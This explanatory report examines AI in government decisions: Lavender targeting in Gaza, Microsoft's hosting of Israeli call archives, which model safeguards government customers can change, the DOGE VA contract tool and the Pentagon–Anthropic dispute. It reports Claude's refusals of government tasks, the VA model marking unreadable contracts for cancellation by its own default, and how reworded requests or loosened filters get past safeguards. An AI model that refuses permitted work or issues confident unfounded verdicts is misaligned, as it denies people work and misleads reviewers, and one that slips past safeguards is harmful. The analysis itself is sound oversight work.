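Some officers defended the system. One said that in war there was no time to investigate every junior militant. B. trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. B.'s view is a reasonable argument for a consistent rule, but it is much weaker if the army relaxed the rule whenever it ran short of targets.

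### Why a 90% result would not cover a lower threshold

The sample was probably large enough, since a result of 90% from 300 names has a margin of error of about three percentage points. But the sample could only measure Lavender's accuracy at the threshold and under the definition in use at the time.

Suppose the staff drew their sample from the 20,000 people with the highest scores, of whom 18,000 were militants. If the army then lowered the threshold to mark 37,000 people, it would add 17,000 with weaker evidence against them. If 60% of those were militants, another 6,800 people would be marked by mistake, for a total of 8,800. Almost one in four of the people marked would be marked wrongly, but officers might still believe the rate was one in ten. These figures are invented, and the real error rate at each threshold is not public. The army would have needed a new sample each time it lowered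 the threshold, and none of the officers mentioned one.

The definition of Hamas affiliation matters as much as the threshold. According to the officers, staff checked whether people in the sample were affiliated with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's police and civil defence. An officer who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom the officer did not consider militants. If the staff checking the sample used an equally loose definition, they could have counted a civil defence worker as a correct result.

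### The military's denial

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) replied in a statement that The Guardian published in full as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). It said that Lavender was "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", not a list of confirmed operatives whom the military could attack. It denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict who is one. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

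| Claim | Who made it to +972 Magazine | The military's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lavender marked up to 37,000 people | Four officers | It has no such kill list |
| A sample found 90% accuracy | Several officers | No mention of a sample |
| The threshold fell when targets ran short | B. | No mention of a threshold |
| Officers checked only that the target was a man | Several officers, with B. giving the figure of 20 seconds | Analysts must verify every target independently |
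| A fixed number of civilian deaths was acceptable | Two officers for the figures of 15 and 20 | Commanders assess each strike individually |

The two accounts are partly compatible, because the military described its directives and the officers described what they did in practice. An army can require independent verification in writing while its staff spend 20 seconds on each name, just as New York's police required a supervisor's approval that staff often skipped. But the officers said their superiors had authorised the short check, and the military's claim that it has no predictive system directly contradicts their account.

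A 2023 lecture by an army officer at Tel Aviv University makes that claim hard to accept. The colonel, who headed the data science and AI centre at Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence agency, described a system that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. The unit first used it in May 2021. The colonel said that the unit ranked the results and set a threshold, and that "people of flesh and blood take the decisions". The colonel did not name Lavender, and the lecture cannot show how officers used any such system after October 2023, but it does show that the military had software of the kind it later denied using.

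The lecture also provides the stated safeguard, because Israeli media reported on it at the time. If B. is right about the threshold and the other officers are right about the checks, the case meets all four conditions for the most worrying kind of reconfiguration. The hardest condition to establish is that a setting changed, because the claim about the threshold comes from one unnamed person. Another officer's account also suggests that settings changed. That officer described adding about 1,200 people to a system that tracked when targets came home, without asking anyone senior, because the number of attacks had fallen.

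### What others have been able to confirm

The Guardian published similar claims in April 2024, but +972 had shared its sources' accounts with the newspaper (Fortune, 2024), so this was not independent confirmation. Separate reporting by the Associated Press gives better support for the claim that Lavender scored people. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026), an intelligence officer told the agency that Lavender rated people from 0 to 100, using factors such as family ties and intercepted calls. This account does not confirm that anyone lowered the threshold.

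The six officers' accounts also conflict on timing. One said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs. But the army reportedly didn't approve the automatic use of Lavender's lists until about two weeks into the war, and another officer said the army added everyone Lavender had marked to the home-tracking system some weeks later. Officers from different units could honestly remember different things. The 37,000 figure is the number of people marked, not the number attacked, and nobody can work out from these accounts how many people the army killed because of a Lavender score.

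*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, accepts that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims unless the military gives them access to its systems. It still concludes that the evidence points to a military more interested in speed than accuracy. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

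The Israeli-made film *NAZA* uses conversations with 24 military and intelligence whistleblowers, and the army rejected their testimony, according to CNA's *Israel army rejects testimonies in film about AI-powered killing in Gaza* (2026). That is four times as many people as +972 interviewed in 2024. However, the film protects their identities, so viewers cannot tell whether any of them also spoke to +972. The IDF (2024) still describes its tools as big data processing that supports analysts, on a page it last updated in October 2026.

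Critics have turned to the system's legal implications. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), the researchers Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss an analysis which found that Lavender violates international humanitarian law. In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026), Ben Daniel argues that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. Both arguments depend on evidence about how officers used the software, which is still largely anonymous testimony.

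### A million calls an hour

The reporting on Microsoft is based on leaked company documents and 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. According to The Guardian's *‘A million calls an hour’*, published on 6 August 2025, Unit 8200 had been storing recordings of Palestinians' mobile calls since 2022 in a separate, customised area of Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. It typically kept them for about a month. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* adds that the unit's own servers could hold the calls of only tens of thousands of suspects, while Azure could hold those of millions of people. An officer could now listen to past calls by someone who was not a suspect when they were made.

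Several sources said the archive had prevented attacks on Israelis. Three said officers had also used it to prepare airstrikes in Gaza. A senior Microsoft source told the Guardian that the company had instructed Israeli defence officials not to use its systems to identify targets for lethal strikes. If both accounts are right, the instruction did not prevent this use.

Microsoft said it had not known that the unit was storing civilians' calls. The documents suggest that Microsoft's engineers expected raw intelligence, including audio files, and one intelligence source said the purpose was "pretty clear" to the company's staff in Israel. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, met the unit's commander in 2021. The company's records of the meeting describe the data as including sensitive intelligence material and show that Nadella supported gradually moving up to 70% of the unit's data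 to Azure. But the commander does not appear to have said explicitly that the unit planned to store Palestinians' phone calls. Some employees in Israel may therefore have understood the project while executives in the United States knew only that it involved secret intelligence.

### Why the first review found nothing

Microsoft (2025) had already investigated its work for the Israeli military. In May 2025, after interviewing dozens of employees and reading documents, it announced that it had found no evidence that the military had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to harm people, or had broken the company's terms of service. It warned that it could not see what customers did on their own servers or on other companies' clouds, but that doesn't explain why the investigation missed the calls, which were on Microsoft's own servers in the Netherlands.

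A more likely explanation is that Microsoft asked people who had reason to withhold information. The Guardian's *Microsoft investigates Israeli military’s use of Azure cloud storage* (2025) reports that the review relied partly on assurances from staff in Israel, and that executives later doubted those assurances. Some of the employees who managed the unit's projects had served in it or were still reservists. One source said executives wondered whether these employees felt more loyal to the military than to Microsoft.

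The review may also have been too narrow. Employees and the press had mostly raised concerns about the use of Microsoft's technology to target people in Gaza. But an archive of everyone's phone calls could break Microsoft's rule against mass surveillance even if no one used it to plan a strike.

### What Microsoft could learn without listening

On 15 August Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate the new allegations. Brad Smith, the company's president, told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the review had examined Microsoft's own records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. Neither the firm nor Microsoft opened the customer's files. Smith wrote that the records supported parts of the Guardian's reporting, and cited the Israeli defence ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

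Such records can show which customer is storing data, where and how much, but not what the data is. According to the leaked files, the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes stored in the Netherlands by July 2025. The Guardian converted that to about 200 million hours of audio, but the same space could hold drone footage, and some of the data may have belonged to other units. Microsoft needed someone to tell it that the files were phone calls. Smith acknowledged this by thanking the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not obtain because of its privacy commitments.

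This explains why the company's conclusion was cautious. AP News' *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (2025) reports that the review had determined that the military was using Microsoft's products to help carry out mass surveillance. Smith claims less in his memo, which mentions evidence for "elements" of the reporting but does not say that the company had confirmed what was in the archive.

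Microsoft could reasonably refuse to read the files, because hospitals, banks and other governments also use Azure, and few of them would trust a supplier that searched their data whenever a newspaper made an allegation. But Microsoft didn't need to read the files to notice that a signals intelligence agency was sending it a vast and growing amount of data, or to ask the agency in writing what the data was.

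### What the cut-off stopped

Smith announced on 25 September that Microsoft had disabled certain subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services. Microsoft did not need the customer's consent, and Amazon had used the same power to suspend police face searches. Lawfare calls this power a "kill switch" and argues that companies able to limit a state's surveillance have new responsibilities. Israeli officials could fairly ask why a foreign company should decide which intelligence methods they use, particularly if the archive had saved lives. Microsoft said that it was a company, not a government, and could choose which services to sell.

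Unit 8200 probably kept most of the recordings, because it appears to have moved them before Microsoft cut off its access. The archive, as much as 8,000 terabytes, seems to have left the Netherlands in early August, within days of the Guardian's first report, according to the Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer the data to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the IDF responded to questions about this. Microsoft also could not stop the unit from intercepting new calls.

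Microsoft had hosted the archive for about three years and withdrew its services seven weeks after journalists described it. The case shows that a supplier can enforce its terms against a military customer when it runs the service itself. It gives little reason to expect that a supplier will discover a breach, since Microsoft had looked for one a few months earlier and found none.

Microsoft has since tried to fix that. In its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, released in June 2026, the company promises closer checks before it signs national security contracts, regular reviews as circumstances change, better guidance for staff and an anonymous channel for their concerns. *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) reports that the company will also change how it oversees employees who hold security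 clearances from foreign governments. This change addresses the problem of divided loyalty most directly. The anonymous channel might also have helped if someone who understood the project had wanted to report it. None of the measures lets Microsoft see more of what a customer stores.

The Decoder, citing the Israeli newspaper Globes, reports that the head of Microsoft Israel left in May 2026 after an internal investigation into the subsidiary's work with the defence ministry. Most of the business continued after the cut-off, including Windows and Office licences and Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel. i24NEWS reports that two advocacy groups filed a privacy complaint in the Netherlands in December 2026, alleging that Microsoft's Dutch facility also held data linked to an Israeli government app that Palestinians use (*Microsoft faces Dutch privacy complaint over alleged Israeli surveillance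 of Palestinians*, 2026).

The defence ministry reportedly wants to renew its Microsoft contract at the end of 2026 on a smaller scale. Its technology units have already moved much of their cloud computing to Amazon and Google, which agreed to build data centres in Israel so that government data would stay out of foreign regulators' reach.

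## General-purpose AI in government: which safeguards the customer can change

Microsoft was able to cut off the Israeli intelligence unit because it ran the service the unit used. Companies that develop large language models have the same power over a government customer when the model runs on their servers. They also rely on other safeguards, some of which the customer can change directly or ask the developer to change.

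In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with several developers, including Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini), according to The Jerusalem Post. Unlike ICE's detention tool, these models weren't designed for one particular decision. An employee types instructions in ordinary English, attaches a document and gets an answer. An employee who attaches a contract and asks whether to cancel it is using the model as a decision tool.

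### Six safeguards and who holds them

| Safeguard | What it does | Who holds it | How a government customer could get it changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained refusals | The model declines some requests | Developer | Persuade the developer to train another version |
| Usage policy | Sets written rules on what customers may do | Developer | Negotiate an exception |
| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions before any user's input | Usually the deployer | Edit the text |
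| Input and output filters | Block some requests and answers | Whoever runs the service | Ask the developer to adjust them, or run them itself |
| Monitoring for abuse | Looks for breaches in records of use | Whoever can see the records | Limit what the developer sees |
| Account suspension | Ends access | Whoever runs the service | Run the model where the developer can't reach it |

Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as those for instructions on making a nerve agent. These refusals are built into the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so every copy of the model has them. An agency can't turn them off in a settings menu, although a reworded request sometimes gets past them. The developer can, however, train a version that refuses less. OpenAI has ruled out supplying "guardrails off" models to the Defense Department, but another developer could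 agree to supply them.

A usage policy covers much more than the requests a model refuses. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to direct customers and to people who use Claude through a cloud company or reseller. When Anthropic offered Claude through a US government purchasing schedule, its terms made compliance with the policy a condition of use. The policy prohibits using Claude to make or suggest decisions to investigate, arrest, detain or sentence someone, and using it for facial recognition or predictive policing. Under this wording, ICE could not use Claude to recommend who stays in detention, even if a supervisor made the final decision.

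An earlier version, quoted by Gizmodo, banned "determinations on criminal justice applications", which made it easier to argue that a recommendation was allowed. The FBI, the Secret Service and ICE reportedly found even that version too restrictive.

Governments can negotiate exceptions. Anthropic reserves the right to tailor its restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal powers if it judges that the remaining safeguards are adequate. Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* describes one set of exceptions, which let selected agencies use Claude for lawful foreign intelligence analysis but left the other restrictions in place, including those on disinformation campaigns. The public can therefore read the general rules without knowing which ones apply to a particular agency.

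Developers also rewrite their general rules. Anthropic explained in its *Usage policy update* that it was replacing a blanket approach to political content with narrower bans on deception, disruption and voter targeting. Users had complained that the old rules hindered policy research and civic education. Outsiders could dispute this change because Anthropic announced it, whereas almost nobody could dispute ICE's change to its flight-risk points when it happened.

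The deployer usually writes the system prompt. A benefit office might instruct its model never to recommend stopping a payment, and then cite that instruction as a safeguard. An employee could delete the instruction in seconds, and the developer would not know unless it happened to be checking that customer's prompts. For the claimant, deleting the instruction is as serious as changing a threshold, and it takes less technical skill.

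Filters are separate programs that check what users ask and what the model answers. Whoever runs them can make them stricter or looser without retraining the model. Some loosening is sensible, because a filter that stops criminals from asking about software flaws may also block questions from a government team trying to fix them. Anthropic lets customers apply for adjusted safeguards in cybersecurity and the life sciences, but it decides who qualifies.

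Google has reportedly given the government more say. An April 2026 deal for classified work requires it to help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request, according to The Jerusalem Post's summary of a report by The Information. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's claim to keep "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms. Fortune (2026) reports that Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called the deal "shameful" and wrote that Google "affirms it can't veto usage".

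Turner describes two separate concessions, because a developer that couldn't veto a use might still keep a filter that blocked it, and one that loosened its filters might still be free to object. If Google has conceded both, it would have to rely mainly on the model's training or on ending the contract.

### What changes when the model moves

Typically, trained refusals and the usage policy apply wherever the model runs. The developer's power to filter, monitor and suspend use typically depends on who operates the servers. A contract can change any of these arrangements.

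| Where the model runs | Filters | Monitoring | Suspension |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The developer's servers | Developer runs and updates them | Developer can examine requests and answers, within agreed privacy limits | Developer can cut off access |
| A government cloud run by another company | Developer or cloud company runs them | Developer may receive only usage figures | Developer may need the cloud company's help |
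| A classified network | Whoever operates the model there runs them | Only people with security clearance can look, if the contract allows it | Developer can do it only if it operates the service |
| The customer's own machines | Customer can usually remove them | Developer sees nothing unless the customer shares records | Developer can end the contract, but the software may keep working |

If a developer releases a model's weights for anyone to download, it keeps no technical control over how a government uses them.

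A developer that sells its model through another company's cloud can lose information about how customers use it. Under an older contract for Claude on Google's cloud (Anthropic, 2024), Anthropic received data on how much customers used the model, but not the content of their requests. It might have learned from this data that an agency had sent a million requests, but not that the agency was ranking detainees. Customers did have to cooperate with reasonable requests for information, so Anthropic could have asked what the agency was using Claude for.

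OpenAI argues that it avoided this problem with the Pentagon. Its *Our agreement with the Department of War* says the company supplies its models only through the cloud, runs its own safety systems and keeps staff with security clearances involved. It does not put them on "edge" devices, such as a computer aboard a drone, where it would have much less control. OpenAI expects these arrangements to let it check for itself that the department respects three red lines. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI* lists these as mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems.

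This is a much stronger arrangement than Amazon's 99% threshold, which police could ignore. But OpenAI's filters can examine only the text of a request and its answer. If an analyst asks for a summary of someone's messages, the text may not show whether that person is a foreign spy or an American whose messages the agency has no right to hold. Automated decisions are even harder to recognise, because the request looks the same whether an official will reconsider the answer or simply act on it.

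### A contract tool written in a day

In February 2025 President Trump gave federal agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for military veterans, had 76,000 contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience of health care or government, came to help from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body then run by Elon Musk. ProPublica (2025) reports that he started on 17 March and wrote the first version of an AI tool the next day.

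The tool sent contracts to older OpenAI models that the VA already had access to. It prompted them first to extract details such as the supplier and the value, then to judge whether the contract was "munchable", meaning that the VA could cancel it. Each prompt included only the first 10,000 characters of the contract, or about 2,500 words by ProPublica's estimate. This limit puzzled experts because newer OpenAI models could take more than 50 times as much text. Lavingia said he had to use what the VA had bought.

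*DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts*, a ProPublica analysis reprinted by the Orlando Advocate, includes the wording of the tool's prompt. Most of the settings of an older decision tool have a counterpart in that prompt.

| Setting in an older tool | Counterpart in the VA prompt |
| --- | --- |
| Input data | The first 10,000 characters of the contract |
| Risk levels | Level 0: direct patient care. Level 1: necessary consultants whose work VA staff could not take over. Level 2 and above: "multiple layers removed from veterans care" |
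| Threshold | The line between levels 1 and 2 |
| Decision matrix | For open-ended supply contracts: keep medical devices, cancel recruitment, consider cancelling other services that are not "core medical/benefits" |
| Exceptions | Keep audits, safety inspections and compliance reviews |
| Default when information is missing | None given |

Under a second rule, which applied regardless of level, any service that VA employees could easily provide themselves was munchable. This reason appeared in a third of the cases the model flagged. Lavingia acknowledged to ProPublica that the VA could not hire people to take over such work because of a hiring freeze.

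The phrase "multiple layers removed from veterans care" served as a threshold, but unlike a score of 70, it had no fixed value. The model classified an internet connection for VA offices as too far removed from care. A hospital manager would probably have disagreed, but the prompt contained nothing about how a hospital works.

Parts of the prompt also conflicted. Its instructions were to keep contracts for maintaining critical medical equipment but cancel "healthcare technology management", a term hospitals use for maintaining that equipment. It listed compliance audits as an exception, but the model marked many of them for cancellation as "soft services". In one case the model described the work as essential to accurate medical records but flagged it for cancellation.

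### What the model did when it could not tell

One contract was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely. The model entered "not found" for every detail it was meant to extract, then marked the contract as munchable on the grounds that there was no evidence of a link to essential medical care.

The model had supplied a default that Lavingia had not written. The prompt let it answer "N/A" for changes to an existing contract, but gave it no option for a contract it could not interpret. Robodebt similarly raised debts by default against people who had not replied.

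Such a default can greatly change the result. Suppose a tool reviews 1,000 contracts, and the opening pages of 400 do not make clear what the contract is for. Of the other 600, the model marks 60 for cancellation. The cancellation list has 60 entries if a sentence in the prompt tells the model to keep unclear contracts, and 460, almost eight times as many, if that sentence tells it to cancel them.

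The VA prompt also contained traces of earlier versions, including a heading about "past analysis errors" that listed three more types of contract as munchable, among them backup administrative roles and some building work. Lavingia thought this probably came from a session in which a DOGE colleague had complained that the tool was "not being aggressive enough". ProPublica found no correction to make the tool flag fewer contracts, although it was clearly flagging some it should have kept. In 2014, ICE also adjusted its detention tool to suit its users, but that rewrite loosened some rules and tightened others.

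### Who checked the list

The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. Lavingia said he gave VA employees the list with the "munchable" contracts at the top, and that nobody cancelled a contract "without human review". The VA's press secretary said the reviewers of each decision included contracting experts and senior staff.

There is some evidence for this. The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, including some worth as little as $35,000, and Lavingia said VA staff later corrected such errors. VA officials said they had ended nearly 600 contracts in total. Even if all of those were on the list, more than 1,400 flagged contracts had not been ended when ProPublica published its findings in June 2025, though some may have been awaiting cancellation.

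The quality of the review is less certain. ProPublica found that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen contracts on the list, including one to maintain a gene sequencing machine used to develop cancer treatments. Employees said they could not see who made the final decisions. Earlier in the year, before Lavingia arrived, one employee had only a few hours to defend a contract, and an internal email limited such defences to 255 characters. If the same limit applied to Lavingia's list, employees would have had about 40 words to defend each contract.

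Two senators, Richard Blumenthal and Angus King, asked the VA's inspector general to investigate the cancellations, according to ProPublica.

DOGE was far more open than ICE about how its tool worked. Lavingia published a version of the code online in late March 2025, with Musk's approval, and VA contractors wrote to ask him how to protect their contracts. Researchers needed six years to get ICE's scoring rules. The VA case is therefore a poor example of the most worrying kind of reconfiguration, because the tool was new and the public could read its instructions. But the public could not see which contracts the VA had cancelled or why.

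### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

In April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), which funds research in subjects such as history and literature. *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, a case summary by the legal advocacy group Constitutional Accountability Center, describes how DOGE staff chose the grants. They searched grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrant" and "gay", but not for "white" or "heterosexual". They also used ChatGPT to find "grants involving DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). ChatGPT applied the label to grants because they involved particular races, ethnicities, religions or genders.

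The VA prompt targeted DEI too, without defining it, but the model flagged very few contracts for DEI. Procurement experts told ProPublica that the first few pages of a contract were unlikely to mention it. Descriptions of humanities research usually name the people studied, so a search for DEI can catch far more grants than contracts. To predict what a prompt will do, an agency therefore has to test it on the documents the prompt will be applied to.

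Scholars, academic societies and the Authors Guild, which represents writers, sued. At first the government produced only 23 documents that came from the NEH. In December 2025 Judge Colleen McMahon ordered it to hand over DOGE's records as well, including a shared spreadsheet officials had used to review the grants. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities* reports that the government produced about 3,700 documents the following month. McMahon then ordered it to release another 96 that it had withheld.

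On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled the cancellations unlawful on three grounds. The government had discriminated against grantees for their perceived views, in breach of the First Amendment. It had also violated the right to equal protection by classifying grants by race, sex, religion and other traits without a legitimate reason. Congress had also never given DOGE the power to cancel the grants.

McMahon did not let the government blame the software. "One cannot treat ChatGPT and the government as distinct actors for constitutional purposes," McMahon wrote, according to the Miami Herald. The judge found "not a scintilla of evidence" that DOGE staff had meaningfully reviewed whether ChatGPT's reasons made sense. In *State v. Loomis*, it was enough that the judge could disregard the risk score, whereas McMahon looked for evidence that officials had exercised their discretion.

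The NEH has begun restoring the grants, according to the Free Speech Center. The government appealed on 6 July to the federal appeals court that covers New York. In August McMahon ordered that 2.5% of the grant money be held back for possible legal fees, so the scholars may not receive the full amount until the appeals are over.

### Whether a usage policy would have helped

Both projects used OpenAI's models. OpenAI's Pentagon deal has a red line against high-stakes automated decisions, but it came later and covers a different department. Even if the red line had applied, DOGE could have argued that the decisions were not automated, because a person approved each cancellation.

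Anthropic's current policy addresses this argument more directly, though neither project is known to have used Claude. In areas the policy classifies as high-risk, a qualified person with the authority to change a recommendation must "meaningfully review" it before anyone acts on it. The person affected must also know that AI was involved. Approving a list without checking the reasons would not count as meaningful review. McMahon's findings suggest that DOGE would have failed this requirement on the grants, if the policy treats a scholar's funding as high-risk.

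Such a rule would be harder to apply to the VA contracts, because Anthropic wrote these requirements to protect individuals who receive advice or are the subject of a decision. When the VA cancels a maintenance contract, the decision is about a company, but the patients and nurses who use the equipment may get hurt.

A developer would also struggle to enforce the rule. The prompts and answers might show that an agency was choosing which grants to cancel, but not whether a qualified person then read the grant files. To check that, the developer would need the agency's records of who reviewed each case, how long each review took and how often the reviewers disagreed with the model.

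### How a prompt differs from an older setting

ICE headquarters had to rewrite points and tables to change its detention tool, and Kentucky's legislature passed a law to attach a bail recommendation to the state's risk scores. Lavingia could change the VA's criteria by typing a sentence. This ease makes mistakes simpler both to introduce and to fix. Before adopting a new prompt, an agency can run the old and new versions on the same few hundred contracts and have experienced staff examine every label that changes.

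An old decision is harder to reconstruct if it relied on a language model rather than a scoring tool. Anyone with the score and the threshold can work out what a scoring tool recommended, but a language model may give different answers to the same prompt, and the developer may since have updated or withdrawn it. An agency would need to keep the prompt, the document, the model version and the answer for each case.

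Unlike ICE's tool, models also produce written reasons. ProPublica used these to spot contradictions within individual cases in the VA tool's output. But written reasons can mislead a reviewer who is short of time. Waldo Jaquith, who once oversaw IT contracting at the US Treasury, told ProPublica that AI gives "convincing looking answers that are frequently wrong".

In principle, a language model can decline a task, unlike ICE's software. But developers mostly train models to refuse requests that look dangerous, and a question about a maintenance contract looks routine. In the ceiling lift case, the model would have done more good by reporting that it lacked the information to decide. A developer can train models to do this more often, and an agency can ask for it in the prompt, but an agency in a hurry can also tell the model to answer only yes or no.

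Finally, a developer that hosts the model may have its own record of what the agency asked. The scholars who sued over their grants depended on the government's files and needed repeated court orders to get them. A developer's logs could have provided a dated second copy that agency staff could not edit. Agencies have good reasons to limit such logs, since their requests may contain medical records or state secrets. They could keep the logs themselves and give an inspector access, but then the organisation under investigation would hold the evidence.

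## The 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over limits on use

A government that dislikes a developer's limits can demand that the developer remove them, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic in the winter of 2025–26. Anthropic kept two limits, and the government blacklisted the company. Both sides argued in public, and the lawsuits that followed put their emails and internal memos on the record.

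### From negotiation to blacklist

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had a dedicated version called Claude Gov. By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The policy always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which Claude might pick a target and launch a strike by itself. The Pentagon had not treated these bans as a security problem. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

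In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept the two bans. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, so other suppliers faced the same demand.

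Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept. Hegseth said that if it refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger and the second that it is indispensable. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. He had repeatedly offered during the negotiations to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

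About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the supply chain label and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to impose that bar. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, wrote to Amodei in an email about the latest contract draft, "I think we are very close here."

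### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two separate laws. Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts, which reached opposite results.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a national security system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage an IT product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise manipulate it |
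| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin held that section 3252 is aimed at covert acts, such as hiding malicious code, and that a company does not become a saboteur by openly insisting on contract terms. The Pentagon's whole case for the designation was a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence that once it has delivered a model for the Pentagon's systems, it cannot change the model, switch it off or see what anyone asks it. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers also test each new model before using it. The government offered no evidence to the contrary and conceded that Claude was no riskier than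 any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could no longer trust the company.

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view of the risk. Katsas noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped Claude from performing tasks for government users. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude to be used in an operation abroad.

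Lin's account makes both problems look smaller. One set of refusals occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In the dispute over the operation, an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude to a software supplier, and Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. But a military planner could reasonably worry about a model that sometimes declines tasks. Section 4713 also covers that worry more easily, since it does not require an adversary and extends to manipulating a product's operation. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought even this law did not authorise the exclusion.

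The courts disagreed about free speech, and the wording of the statutes does not explain why. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, and cited the complaint in the memo that the company had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. The appeals court, as quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), answered that Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI for years without reprisals, and that Hegseth acted only when the company refused a contract term.

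The timing fits both explanations because Amodei's final refusal was also a public statement. The memo is better evidence because it lists both the contract terms and the press coverage as reasons. Anthropic's criticism therefore probably contributed to the decision. It is harder to know what Hegseth would have done if the company had refused in private.

Both courts accept that the Pentagon may stop buying from Anthropic. They disagree about how much further it may go.

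### Where the lawsuits stand

The exclusion under section 4713 remains in force because the appeals court refused to suspend it in April and later upheld it. After the April decision, MeriTalk reported that defence contractors could not use Claude in Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere, and that other federal agencies could keep using it. In August, Lin also ruled against the government-wide ban. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

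Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the other case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

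Meanwhile, the government has wanted Anthropic's newer technology. According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), in May, while officials were working out how to adopt Mythos, then Anthropic's most powerful model, government lawyers argued that the company might "pull the plug" for ideological reasons. News reports cited by Lin say that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Mythos around April. That makes it hard to believe that the whole department considered Anthropic a likely saboteur.

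### What other suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement as the talks with Anthropic collapsed. The contract language published by OpenAI lets the department use its system "for all lawful purposes", which is essentially the term Anthropic had refused. OpenAI nevertheless says that it has red lines against mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. Critics asked why the Pentagon would give OpenAI what it had just denied Anthropic, according to Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*

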